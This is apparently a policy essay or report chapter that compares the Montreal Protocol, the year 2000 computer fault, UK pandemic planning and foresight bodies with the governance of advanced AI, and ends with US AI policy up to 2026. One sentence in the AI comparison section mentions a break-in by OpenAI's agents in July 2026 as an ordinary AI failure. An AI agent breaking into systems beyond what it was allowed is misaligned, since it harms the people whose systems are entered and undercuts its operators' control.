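Negotiators completed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Flights through the hole produced strong evidence that chlorine was causing it, which NASA announced two weeks after the signing. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, gave developing countries ten more years, and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

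Those cuts were too small to stop chlorine from rising in the stratosphere. However, the treaty required its members to review the limits at least every four years. It also let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, without each parliament having to ratify the change. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

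In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the agreement would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had acted alone. Scholars disagree about what made the agreement possible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited scientists and diplomats who acted before they had proof. Others point out that DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, so a ban would create a market for its new products. In this respect DuPont resembles the firms in the climate studies that supported rules that hurt their competitors more.

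### The year 2000 computer fault

Early programmers saved scarce memory by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) dates the first discussion of the problem, among computer specialists, to the 1980s. Politicians took notice only in the late 1990s, when it was too late for a cheap and complete repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* reports that the cost forecast at the first congressional hearing, in April 1996, was $30 billion for the federal government and up to $600 billion worldwide. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline.

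The federal government spent about $8.5 billion, less than a third of the forecast. Nobody knows the full cost. John Koskinen, who led Clinton's council, estimated that the world spent $200 billion, half of it American, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists higher estimates, including $320 billion from the market research company IDC and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. The organisations that owned the computers paid most of the cost. AT&T, for example, raised its repair estimate from $300 million to $900 million, according to an earlier report by the Senate committee.

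Very little went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. Stephen Horn, who chaired the equivalent House subcommittee, argued that boards of directors would never have let companies waste hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000).

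Quiggin thought that most of the money had been wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet these countries had no serious failures either. He argued that for all but a few critical systems, it would have been cheaper to repair faults as they appeared, a policy he called "fix on failure". Most small businesses seem to have done this successfully.

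The Senate committee attributed the late starters' good luck to borrowing tools and experience from the countries that went first, doing more work in the last two months than outsiders noticed, setting computer clocks back as a stopgap, and having staff ready to run services by hand. Quiggin replied that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have copied Italy. He also thought countries with older machines should have suffered more, because old code was the source of the problem.

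Quiggin's best evidence was available before the deadline. Consultants expected about 35% of all the failures to occur during 1999, as organisations entered financial years that ended in 2000. No critical system failed that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That was a fair central estimate, but it didn't rule out failures. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no failures is consistent with an expected number as high as three. With 65% of the problems still to come, up to five or six critical failures remained possible. Many important systems had also been repaired by then, which partly explains why so little went wrong in 1999. The evidence was clearer for embedded chips, which control machinery and were behind the most frightening forecasts. In late 1998 experts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but by the end of 1999 testing had reduced the estimate to 0.001%.

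Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that IDC blamed hype for $70 billion of the worldwide cost. That is about a fifth of IDC's own figure for the total, so even this criticism implies that most of the spending was reasonable. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission rejected the criticism because IDC had based its comparison on countries such as Russia and Vietnam that depended less on computers.

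Quiggin's answer to Horn is that managers had good reason to overspend. A manager who waited and was wrong would face blame and probably a lawsuit, while one who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite incentives in disaster policy, where preparedness won no votes. Managers risked doing too much because everyone knew the date and a court could easily identify the culprit.

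### UK pandemic planning

Mengesha and colleagues note that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and in 2019 many experts thought Britain was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett (2024), the judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. For a population of 67 million, that means

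67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

Officials wrote the strategy to cope with deaths on this scale, because they believed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. It contained little on mass testing, quarantine or border controls. Officials did plan to trace the contacts of people with other new infections, but they assumed that these outbreaks would stay small. In the 2019 risk assessment, the worst reasonable case was 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from any other emerging disease, and the death toll from Covid-19 fell between these figures.

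British officials had plenty of warning. In February 2016, they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. They listed 12 actions, including a study of how South Korea had used quarantine, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The finding was that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The board that ministers set up in response did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

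When Covid-19 arrived, British ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown. South Korea and Taiwan scaled up testing quickly and isolated people who might be infectious. Both are democracies, so elections do not explain the British failure. Both had suffered badly from earlier coronaviruses, while Britain had hardly any cases, which suggests that their readiness came more from experience than from foresight.

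Hallett thought SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, so she disagreed with witnesses who called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation. Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, thought that planning to cope with deaths instead of preventing them had done more harm than planning for influenza. Katharine Hammond, who had run the government's emergency planning secretariat, said it lacked the staff to work through many different scenarios. A treasury official said much the same about economic plans. Mengesha and colleagues had the same shortage of staff time in their AI pilot.

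Hallett put the cost of the government's response at more than £376 billion. Between 2009 and January 2020, the health department committed about £3.8 million to standby research, studies designed in advance that scientists could start as soon as an outbreak began. That is roughly £380,000 a year, or about a millionth of the cost of the response. The comparison overstates the case for preparation, because standby research was a small part of preparedness and no plan could have saved the whole £376 billion. Hallett claimed only that better preparation might have avoided some of the cost.

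Buying in a hurry was expensive too. The Inquiry's procurement report of July 2026 found that the government had wasted nearly two-thirds of about £14.9 billion on defective or unused protective equipment, according to Krol's *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE* (2026) and The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026).

Funding has since risen, but the increase was slow to arrive. The resilience framework of December 2022 came with no new money, and the official in charge of the government's crisis unit told the Inquiry that funding might fall. In March 2026 the government published a new pandemic strategy, which runs to 2030, with £1 billion behind it (UK Government, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*). The money covers the current spending review period, according to a ministerial statement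 in Parallel Parliament (2026). If another pandemic would cost £376 billion, £1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of one by about 0.27 percentage points, or reduces the damage by an equivalent amount.

In October 2026 the government added £33.2 million for eight vaccine projects. HSJ's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026) reports that in the same month the Treasury moved £1 billion over four years from the health department's capital budget to defence. Capital budgets pay for buildings and equipment, so the cut need not affect the pandemic strategy, but Hallett had named poor hospital buildings as one reason the health service could not expand in a crisis. ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026) says the government has also held another large rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, and promised a full report for winter 2026. As with Cygnus, the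 exercise's value will depend on whether anyone carries out the recommendations.

### How advanced AI compares

The table compares advanced AI with the four cases on features that seem to have made planning easier or harder. The scores are judgements, and "disputed" marks those that informed people disagree about.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer | Year 2000 fault | UK pandemic planning | Advanced AI |
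|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Known remedy | Largely: containment | Partly: substitutes still in development | Yes: repair or replace the code | Partly: testing, isolation, stockpiles | No (disputed) |
| Actors to coordinate | A few hundred laboratories | A few producers, then every government | Millions, but most could act alone | One state, with many agencies | A few companies and rival states (disputed) |
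| Visibility of harm | None seen | Hidden until 1985 | Easy to show in a test | Clear from outbreaks abroad | Small harms visible, catastrophe not (disputed) |
| Who bore the cost | Researchers and their funders | Producers and consumers | Owners of computers | Taxpayers | Companies, customers and taxpayers (disputed) |

The remedy for AI is less clear than it was in any of the four histories. In 1974 some uses of CFCs had no good substitute, but chemists knew they needed a gas with similar properties that did not carry chlorine to the stratosphere. Researchers who work on controlling advanced AI disagree about what a solution would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor would rate AI more favourably on this point, because the measures they recommend, such as incident reporting, already exist.

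A handful of companies lead the development of AI, much as a handful made most of the world's CFCs. That similarity is encouraging, but many governments expect AI to give them a lasting advantage over their rivals, and none expected that of refrigerants. The Soviet weapons programme is a closer parallel in this respect, since a state that wants a technology for strategic reasons can ignore a pause that everyone else observes. The number of companies that matter is also uncertain. It will grow if powerful systems become cheap to build, and could shrink if only the richest companies can afford them.

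Ordinary AI failures, such as Knight Capital's trading losses and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, are easy to see. People disagree about whether they are early signs of a catastrophe, as the ozone hole was of wider damage, or just faults that engineers will correct. The last row depends on the remedy. Safety research that also makes products more reliable recovers some of its cost, whereas a long delay would reduce companies' profits and deprive everyone else of AI's benefits. The American calculation on ozone is encouraging because, like Shulman and Thornley's, it shows that one country can gain from acting alone. But a country that slowed its AI companies might tempt its rivals to speed up, a risk that giving up CFCs did not create.

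### When success looks like a false alarm

The economist W. Brian Arthur told a parable about the year 2000 computer bug in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (Arthur, 2000). A German town hears that the year 1000 will bring rats to its public buildings and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats come, and the town's leaders summon the preventers to complain that the town spent a fortune on rats that never existed.

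Many people now call this the prevention paradox: successful prevention removes the evidence that it was necessary. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for something else, a measure that greatly benefits a population but does little for each person in it.) Probability makes the difficulty clearer. Let *q* be the chance that a danger was real and *e* the chance that prevention would stop it. If nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real becomes

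*q* × *e* / (*q* × *e* + 1 − *q*).

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that prevention works nine times in ten, should lower that estimate only to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%, when no disaster follows. The better the prevention, the smaller the change should be. Officials who treat the quiet outcome as proof that they succeeded are reading too much into it, as are sceptics who treat it as proof that the danger was never real.

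Places without protection provide the most informative evidence. If a real danger would strike an unprotected country nine times in ten, and nothing happens there, the 50% probability that the danger was real falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. This is why so much of the argument about the year 2000 is about Italy. The Italians had repaired some critical systems, so their experience is weaker evidence than that of a fully unprotected country, but it is still evidence. Scientists have better evidence in the other cases. Rowe and Martin tested the feared hazard on mice, and atmospheric chemists could measure chlorine and ozone directly. The chemists could also simulate a world without the treaty, and one such study found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

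A mild event can instead make planners overconfident. In 2009 Britain bought vaccines and protective equipment for swine flu, which turned out to be mild for most people. Reviewers called the response effective but warned that a more severe disease would have overwhelmed it. Swine flu had barely tested the government's plan, but Hallett found that the episode gave the government a false sense of security.

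Better evaluation would help, but the people in charge seldom have a reason to ask for it. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars on the year 2000 bug and published a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* found that hardly anyone on either side had changed their mind. Quiggin had earlier suggested officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did before declaring a person a saint. Hallett recommended outside "red teams" to challenge emergency plans. Both blamed advisers who had agreed with one another too readily, though Quiggin was responding to a programme that had probably done too much and Hallett to one that had done too little.

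For AI, a government could ask for evidence before the outcome is known, such as a test comparing how a model behaves with and without a particular safeguard. Such a test can show that the safeguard prevents a specific kind of failure, but it cannot reproduce a catastrophe of the size that worries people. Even a very good evaluation would therefore leave part of the dispute unresolved.

### How far four famous cases can go

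These cases are not a random sample. People who want more planning for AI often cite recombinant DNA and ozone because they went well, and sceptics like to cite the year 2000 problem. Cases that went badly are also easy to find. Doctors and scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the United States did not complete its ban for cars until 1996. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. When everyone ignored a warning and the danger never came, the warning left almost no record, so nobody can say how often ignoring one was the right decision.

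In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged only four to be false alarms. This suggests that critics exaggerate how often regulators act for no reason. The sample came only from disputes that someone had written about, so the result is not an error rate for warnings in general.

Even a random sample of four cases would be too small to show how often such planning succeeds. If three of the four count as successes, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people are incapable of long-term planning, and these cases include scientists and governments who acted on a danger before it did much harm.

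Firth-Butterfield's explanation, that civil systems do not encourage long-term planning, is a little more convincing but incomplete. Under much the same electoral system, Britain resisted limits on CFCs for much of the 1980s, hosted a conference in 1989 to press for their elimination, and later let its pandemic strategy go out of date. One difference is that the Montreal Protocol required governments to reconsider their decisions every four years, while no such duty applied to the 2011 pandemic strategy. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", but they had not begun one when Covid-19 arrived.

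## The record of public bodies set up to look ahead

The Montreal Protocol required governments to review their decisions on a schedule. Several countries have tried to make such reviews routine by giving a public body the job of looking ahead. Most of these bodies could only advise. Some lost their funding or independence when a majority turned against them, while others survived with little power to obstruct anyone. The Dutch flood programme has far more money and legal protection, but hardly anyone in the Netherlands disputes the danger of flooding.

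| Body | Legal basis | Money or staff | Main powers | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Act of 1972 | $21.3 million in 1995 | Advises Congress; obtains information from agencies | 1972–1995 |
| Technology team at the US Government Accountability Office | No statute of its own as of 2020 | Part of an $812 million agency | Advises Congress | Since 2019 |
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001 amendment to the law on parliament | Small office inside parliament | Obtains information; comments on bills | 2001–2006 |
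| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | 2007 amendment to the ombudsman law | A few dozen staff at first | Investigates complaints; joins lawsuits | 2008–2011, then a deputy post |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Standing committee of parliament | Small staff paid by parliament | Answers the government's report on the future | Since 1993, permanent since 2000 |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Act of 2015 | Under £2 million a year | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations | Since 2016 |
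| Dutch Delta Programme | Act in force since 2012 | About €1.1 billion a year | Proposes flood works; has a dedicated fund | Since 2010 |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) after members complained that they had to judge new technologies on the word of the officials who wanted to fund them. The office was meant to identify a technology's likely good and bad effects early. Its founders tried to protect it from party politics with a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Its reports set out options without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts the OTA's output at about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

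Some of this work influenced legislation. In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they could identify dishonest job applicants. Congress drew on the review in 1988, when it banned most private employers from using lie detectors. But such clear effects were only occasional, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided.

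The office also drew criticism when it gave a clear answer. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter argued that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to guide policy. President Reagan had proposed such a defence, and his government continued the programme. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of political bias. Three outside experts commended the paper, but the office's director had chosen them, and Heritage also considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

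Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment the next year. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, said the office had done a good job but duplicated other agencies' work. Members of both parties on its board tried to save it, according to its closing report. One proposal would have kept a smaller staff at another agency for $15 million a year, but Congress did not enact it. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the closure a largely symbolic saving. The federal government spent about $1.5 trillion in 1995, of which the office received roughly one dollar in 70,000.

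Other agencies could do the old office's work, as Packard had argued, but for two decades they did little of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which he had named as a substitute, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year. The old office had produced about 34 documents of all kinds a year.

The GAO set up a larger technology team in 2019, at the urging of Congress. The team had published 32 assessments by March 2025, by its own count in GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, and most of those are about particular uses such as drug development. Brown, then head of the GAO, also described many laws that the agency's work had informed, but credited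 none to a technology assessment.

The team can also suffer in disputes that have nothing to do with technology. The GAO has accused the White House of breaking budget laws, and in May 2026 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's funding by 25%. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that the Senate's November draft would instead raise it by nearly 6%. The 1972 Act is still in force, so Congress could reopen the OTA by appropriating money and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final budget left it out. The House bill of 2026 would also give the US AI testing centre a basis in law, but having one did not keep the OTA open once its funding stopped.

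### Guardians for future generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, appointed the retired judge Shlomo Shoham as its Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills likely to affect future generations. He could not veto a bill, but the Knesset had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinion, and in a crowded session a delay could be nearly as effective as a veto. Much of the evidence about what he changed comes from Shoham himself. Members objected to the office's cost and its interference in their work. When his term ended in 2006 the Knesset did not replace him, and in 2010 it repealed the law.

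Hungary gave its ombudsman stronger powers. Sándor Fülöp, the first to hold the office, could investigate complaints about the environment, take part in court cases and comment on bills. In 2012, a new constitution, which the governing party had passed with its two-thirds majority, reduced the post to deputy under a single general ombudsman. The change also affected the ombudsmen for data protection and minorities, so it was not aimed only at Fülöp's office.

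The same constitution made the state and every citizen responsible for preserving natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on this duty to strike down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy ombudsman had warned against the change, but it was Hungary's president who referred the bill to the court. The duty was effective here because the president could bring a case and the judges were willing to enforce the constitution.

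Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted longer than any other body in the table. Its 17 members of parliament study new technologies and prepare parliament's reply to a report on the future that the government submits once each electoral term. The committee does not normally handle bills or budgets, so ministers seldom have a reason to fight it. Its best-documented achievement is a procedure that requires every government to describe its view of the long term and hear parliament's answer. Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, political scientists at Tampere University, studied the committee and found that this exchange worked fairly well but that the committee had limited influence on legislation.

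Wales tried to change the behaviour of its whole public sector. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires ministers, councils, health boards and other bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and to try to prevent problems. A commissioner can review how they do this and make recommendations. The bodies must publish a response and give reasons if they reject a recommendation.

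The best-known decision linked to the Act is the 2019 cancellation of a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. The then commissioner had opposed the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it because of its cost and environmental damage, which he could have done without the Act. Welsh Labour, the party that cancelled the road, now supports building one, according to *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road* (Mansfield, 2026). The new Welsh government has ordered an 18-month study of road options. Derek Walker, the present commissioner, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*), but he has no power to stop them.

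The Act also did not prevent the closure of a secondary school in the Afan valley. Opponents went to court in 2019, but the judge refused to hear a challenge based on the Act, saying its duties were too general and aspirational to give individuals a claim.

Official reviews have found that the Act has achieved less than its drafters hoped. The Auditor General, who checks Welsh public spending, concluded in 2025 that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Audit Wales found good examples, but also public bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit thought. The Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar verdict in *Fit for the Future?* (2026) and suggested letting the commissioner start legal challenges. It also found that an accounting rule stopped the commissioner from carrying money over from one year to the next to pay for reviews.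 The government controls the budget of the commissioner who is supposed to scrutinise it, so the committee proposed that parliament should appoint and fund him instead.

### How the Dutch programme binds later governments

The Delta Programme plans the Netherlands' flood defences and freshwater supply. The first programme reached parliament in September 2010, and the lower house approved the Delta Act unanimously the following June, according to Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*. It is a commitment device with four parts:

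1. **The statute.** The law requires a new programme every year. A minister who wants to stop planning has to ask parliament to change the law, in public, and cannot just let the work lapse.
2. **The fund.** Money for water projects sits in a separate Delta Fund. Each year the government adds another year to the end of the fund, so engineers can plan works that will outlast several cabinets.
3. **The commissioner.** A Delta Commissioner proposes the programme and reports on progress. The term is seven years and Dutch elections come at least every four, so a commissioner who serves a full term sees at least one change of parliament.
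4. **The revisions.** About every six years the programme re-examines its main strategies. It sorts decisions into those to take now, those that can wait for the next evaluation and those that can wait longer.

The fund keeps the plan from having to compete with hospitals and schools in every budget, and the revisions reduce the risk that the fund will go on paying for the wrong dikes. A group of scientific and statistical institutes also advises the commissioner every year on new evidence. According to the Delta Programme's *The approach*, this group warned that the sea might be rising faster, which led the responsible minister to start a long-term research effort in 2019.

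Envisioning's *Delta Programme* puts the money available at €27.4 billion up to 2050. That is about €1.1 billion a year, or roughly €60 for each person in the Netherlands. Much of it is for maintenance and overheads rather than new investment. An older account of the fund put their share at almost 45%. The programme's proposals also led to legal flood standards, which took effect in 2017. Under these standards, nobody living behind a dike should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood greater than 1 in 100,000 by 2050.

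The Dutch parliament could still undo all this, since it votes on the fund's budget each year and can repeal the Act by an ordinary majority. But ending the Delta Programme would be harder than ending the OTA was. Congress ended the OTA by leaving one small item out of a spending bill, which few voters would have noticed. To end the Delta Programme, a Dutch majority would have to repeal a law, take money from planned dikes and answer a commissioner whose job is to report the consequences.

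### Unusually willing countries

The Dutch record is the most encouraging of the seven, but it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the institution, because nobody can observe how the Netherlands would have fared without the Delta Act. About a quarter of the country lies below sea level, and a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there. Regional water authorities, older than the Dutch state, raise their own taxes for flood defence. Parliament approved the Act unanimously and would probably have spent heavily on dikes without it.

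An independent committee evaluated the Act in 2016 and saw no need to amend it, according to the Delta Programme's *Evaluation of the Delta Act* (2016). The committee could judge whether the commissioner, the fund and the water authorities worked well together, but not whether the defences will hold in 2050. The Centre for Public Impact likewise thought it too early to say whether the programme had met its goals. Flood engineers can at least check an intermediate result, by measuring a dike and calculating the water level it will withstand, while a committee that writes reports about the future has nothing comparable to check.

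Comparing places within a country can show whether a national programme changes local decisions. In *Institutions for long-term problems*, Pot, de Vaan and Dewulf (2024) examined such a programme's influence on seven Dutch municipalities, using their strategies, investment plans and projects, and interviews with officials. However, all seven are in a country already willing to plan ahead. The researchers considered the effects of such institutions to be little studied.

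Governments' reasons for creating these bodies also bias the record. Governments that care about the future are more likely to create them, which makes the bodies look effective. But governments may also create one as an easy substitute for action, which makes the bodies look useless. Seven cases are too few to separate these effects statistically, though a single case can still disprove a general claim. Congress closed the OTA even though it had a statute, a balanced board and a reputation for good work, so these protections are not enough to keep a body open. The survival of Finland's committee disproves the claim that elected politicians always close bodies that ask them to think about the future.

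### Why democracies under-invest, according to Boston

Jonathan Boston, a professor of public policy in New Zealand, has tried to explain why such bodies are necessary and which reforms might work. For his 2017 book he interviewed more than 90 politicians, officials, researchers and business people. *Governing for the Future*, a review of the book by Smith (2018), sets out Boston's three sources of bias towards the present: people are impatient and reason imperfectly; the effects of policies and the actions of later governments are uncertain; and constitutions and party competition reward quick results. The experiments with voters point more to uncertainty than to impatience.

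In the lecture *Governing for the Future*, Boston (2014) suggested that neglecting a problem is unjustified if the harm is serious, people can readily foresee and avoid it, and the necessary steps are easily affordable. Britain's neglect of coronavirus planning comes close to meeting all of these conditions. For advanced AI, better-staffed testing bodies are plainly affordable, but experts dispute whether a catastrophe is foreseeable and whether anyone knows how to avoid it.

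Boston grouped the remedies by what they would change:

- what policymakers care about
- the rewards and penalties they face
- their ability to foresee problems
- the decisions that rules allow them to make
- their exposure to short-term pressure
- their means of acting jointly with others, including other countries

The OTA and the Finnish committee mainly improved foresight, and the Welsh Act added rules about how public bodies should make decisions. The Dutch programme does both. It also shields its funding from short-term pressure and coordinates many authorities. None of the seven can do much about rivalry between countries, which is a large part of the difficulty with AI.

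In the lecture, Boston looked for reforms that were feasible, "modestly effective and broadly desirable". By that standard, regular foresight reports, expert advisers and long-term budget rules are good candidates because many democracies already use them. Giving future people their own seats in parliament is a poor candidate, since nobody can know how they would vote. The book concludes that no single reform would be enough and that countries should combine several, suited to their own institutions. Britain, for example, could make more use of the House of Lords, whose members do not face elections. Combining reforms is sensible, but a country that adopts several at once cannot easily learn which ones worked.

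### The objection to binding later governments

A commitment device makes it harder for a future majority to do what it wants. Thomas Jefferson objected to this in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. He reasoned that the majority that passed a law would no longer exist by then, so every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some debts pay for improvements that benefit later generations, who can fairly share the cost. He also feared that laws that kept expiring would leave people unsure of their property and rights.

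Defenders of long-term policy add that doing nothing also limits future governments. A law that can be repealed leaves the next government more choices than decayed dikes or the irreversible deployment of a dangerous technology. This argument is strong when the harm is well established, as with floods, but weaker when the harm is disputed, because each side can then accuse the other of taking away future choices.

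The risk of locking in a mistake is greater when a technology changes quickly. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and the ban came to cover pesticide residues that posed negligible risk. Congress did not exempt pesticides until 1996. A law that required today's tests for dangerous AI could go out of date much faster.

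The usual answer is to commit to a process and leave its content open. The Delta Act commits the Netherlands to planning, paying and checking, but does not set the height of any dike. All eight regions in the programme expect to adjust their strategies after the 2026 evaluation. An AI law could similarly guarantee a testing body's funding while requiring the body to revise its tests.

Legislators can build in reconsideration in two ways, and they differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under a review clause, officials must re-examine the law by a set date, but it stays in force unless parliament changes it. Under an expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, the law lapses unless parliament renews it. Suppose a programme needs 30 years to work and its law expires every six. It must survive four renewals, and if each has a 90% chance, it will last the full 30 years with a probability of

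0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

If the law instead had a review every six years, and parliament had a 3% chance of repealing it each time, the probability of the law surviving four reviews would be 0.97⁴, or about 89%. An annual budget acts like a one-year expiry clause. A body with a 97% chance of surviving each year's budget has about an even chance of lasting 22 years, which is about how long Congress funded the OTA.

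Expiry clauses suit emergency powers and restrictions, because the reason for them may disappear. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 lapsed after two years, and the House of Commons could vote every six months on whether to end them sooner. Review suits work that is useless if it stops halfway, such as building dikes or training people to evaluate AI. The drawback of an expiry clause is that opponents can end a law just by preventing a vote to renew it. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

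Review clauses also have a weakness, since a government can hold a review late, hold it badly or ignore the result. In 2020 Wales's Auditor General called for a review of the Future Generations Act, and five years later the government had not acted on the recommendation as he had hoped. The interval between reviews also has to fit the subject. Six years between full evaluations is reasonable for sea levels, but a test written for the best AI systems of 2020 would have been useless long before 2026. The Dutch ask their scientists every year whether something has changed, even though their problem develops over decades.

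## How governments have planned for AI since 2017

Legislators have had much less time to plan for AI than Dutch engineers have to plan for rising seas. The European Union's 2021 draft of its first AI law had no rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and the EU had to rewrite the law before passing it. American policy changed when a new president took office and again during his term. Britain set up a well-funded testing body that relies on voluntary cooperation. China published a plan in 2017 that runs to 2030, but wrote several of its main AI rules soon after new products appeared.

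### The United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing, so officials were preparing for systems that did not exist yet. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Days later the Commerce Department announced a US centre for testing AI. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to the news site NOTUS. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

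The new administration kept the centre but changed its emphasis. In June 2025 it removed "safety" from the centre's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 the administration appointed a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since then. In August, according to ABC News, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

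Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the executive branch might alter or mute unwelcome findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Congress has not yet given the centre a permanent basis in law, so the administration could make all these changes without a vote.

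The administration became more interested in safety in spring 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos alarmed intelligence officials with its ability to find weaknesses in software. On May 21 Trump declined to sign an order on reviewing new models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). On June 2 he signed a narrower version, which cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The review is voluntary, and companies do not have to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

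On September 29 the leaders of several AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes the legal standing of both. The table lists them with the two earlier orders.

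| Measure | What companies must do | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report on very large models and their safety tests | Binding under an existing law; revoked in January 2025 |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Nothing; it invites them to submit models for review | Any president can revoke it |
| Accord with developers, September 2026 | Keep promises set out on one page | No penalties and no timeline |
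| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Nothing | No basis in statute and no budget |

Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the signatories keep their promises.

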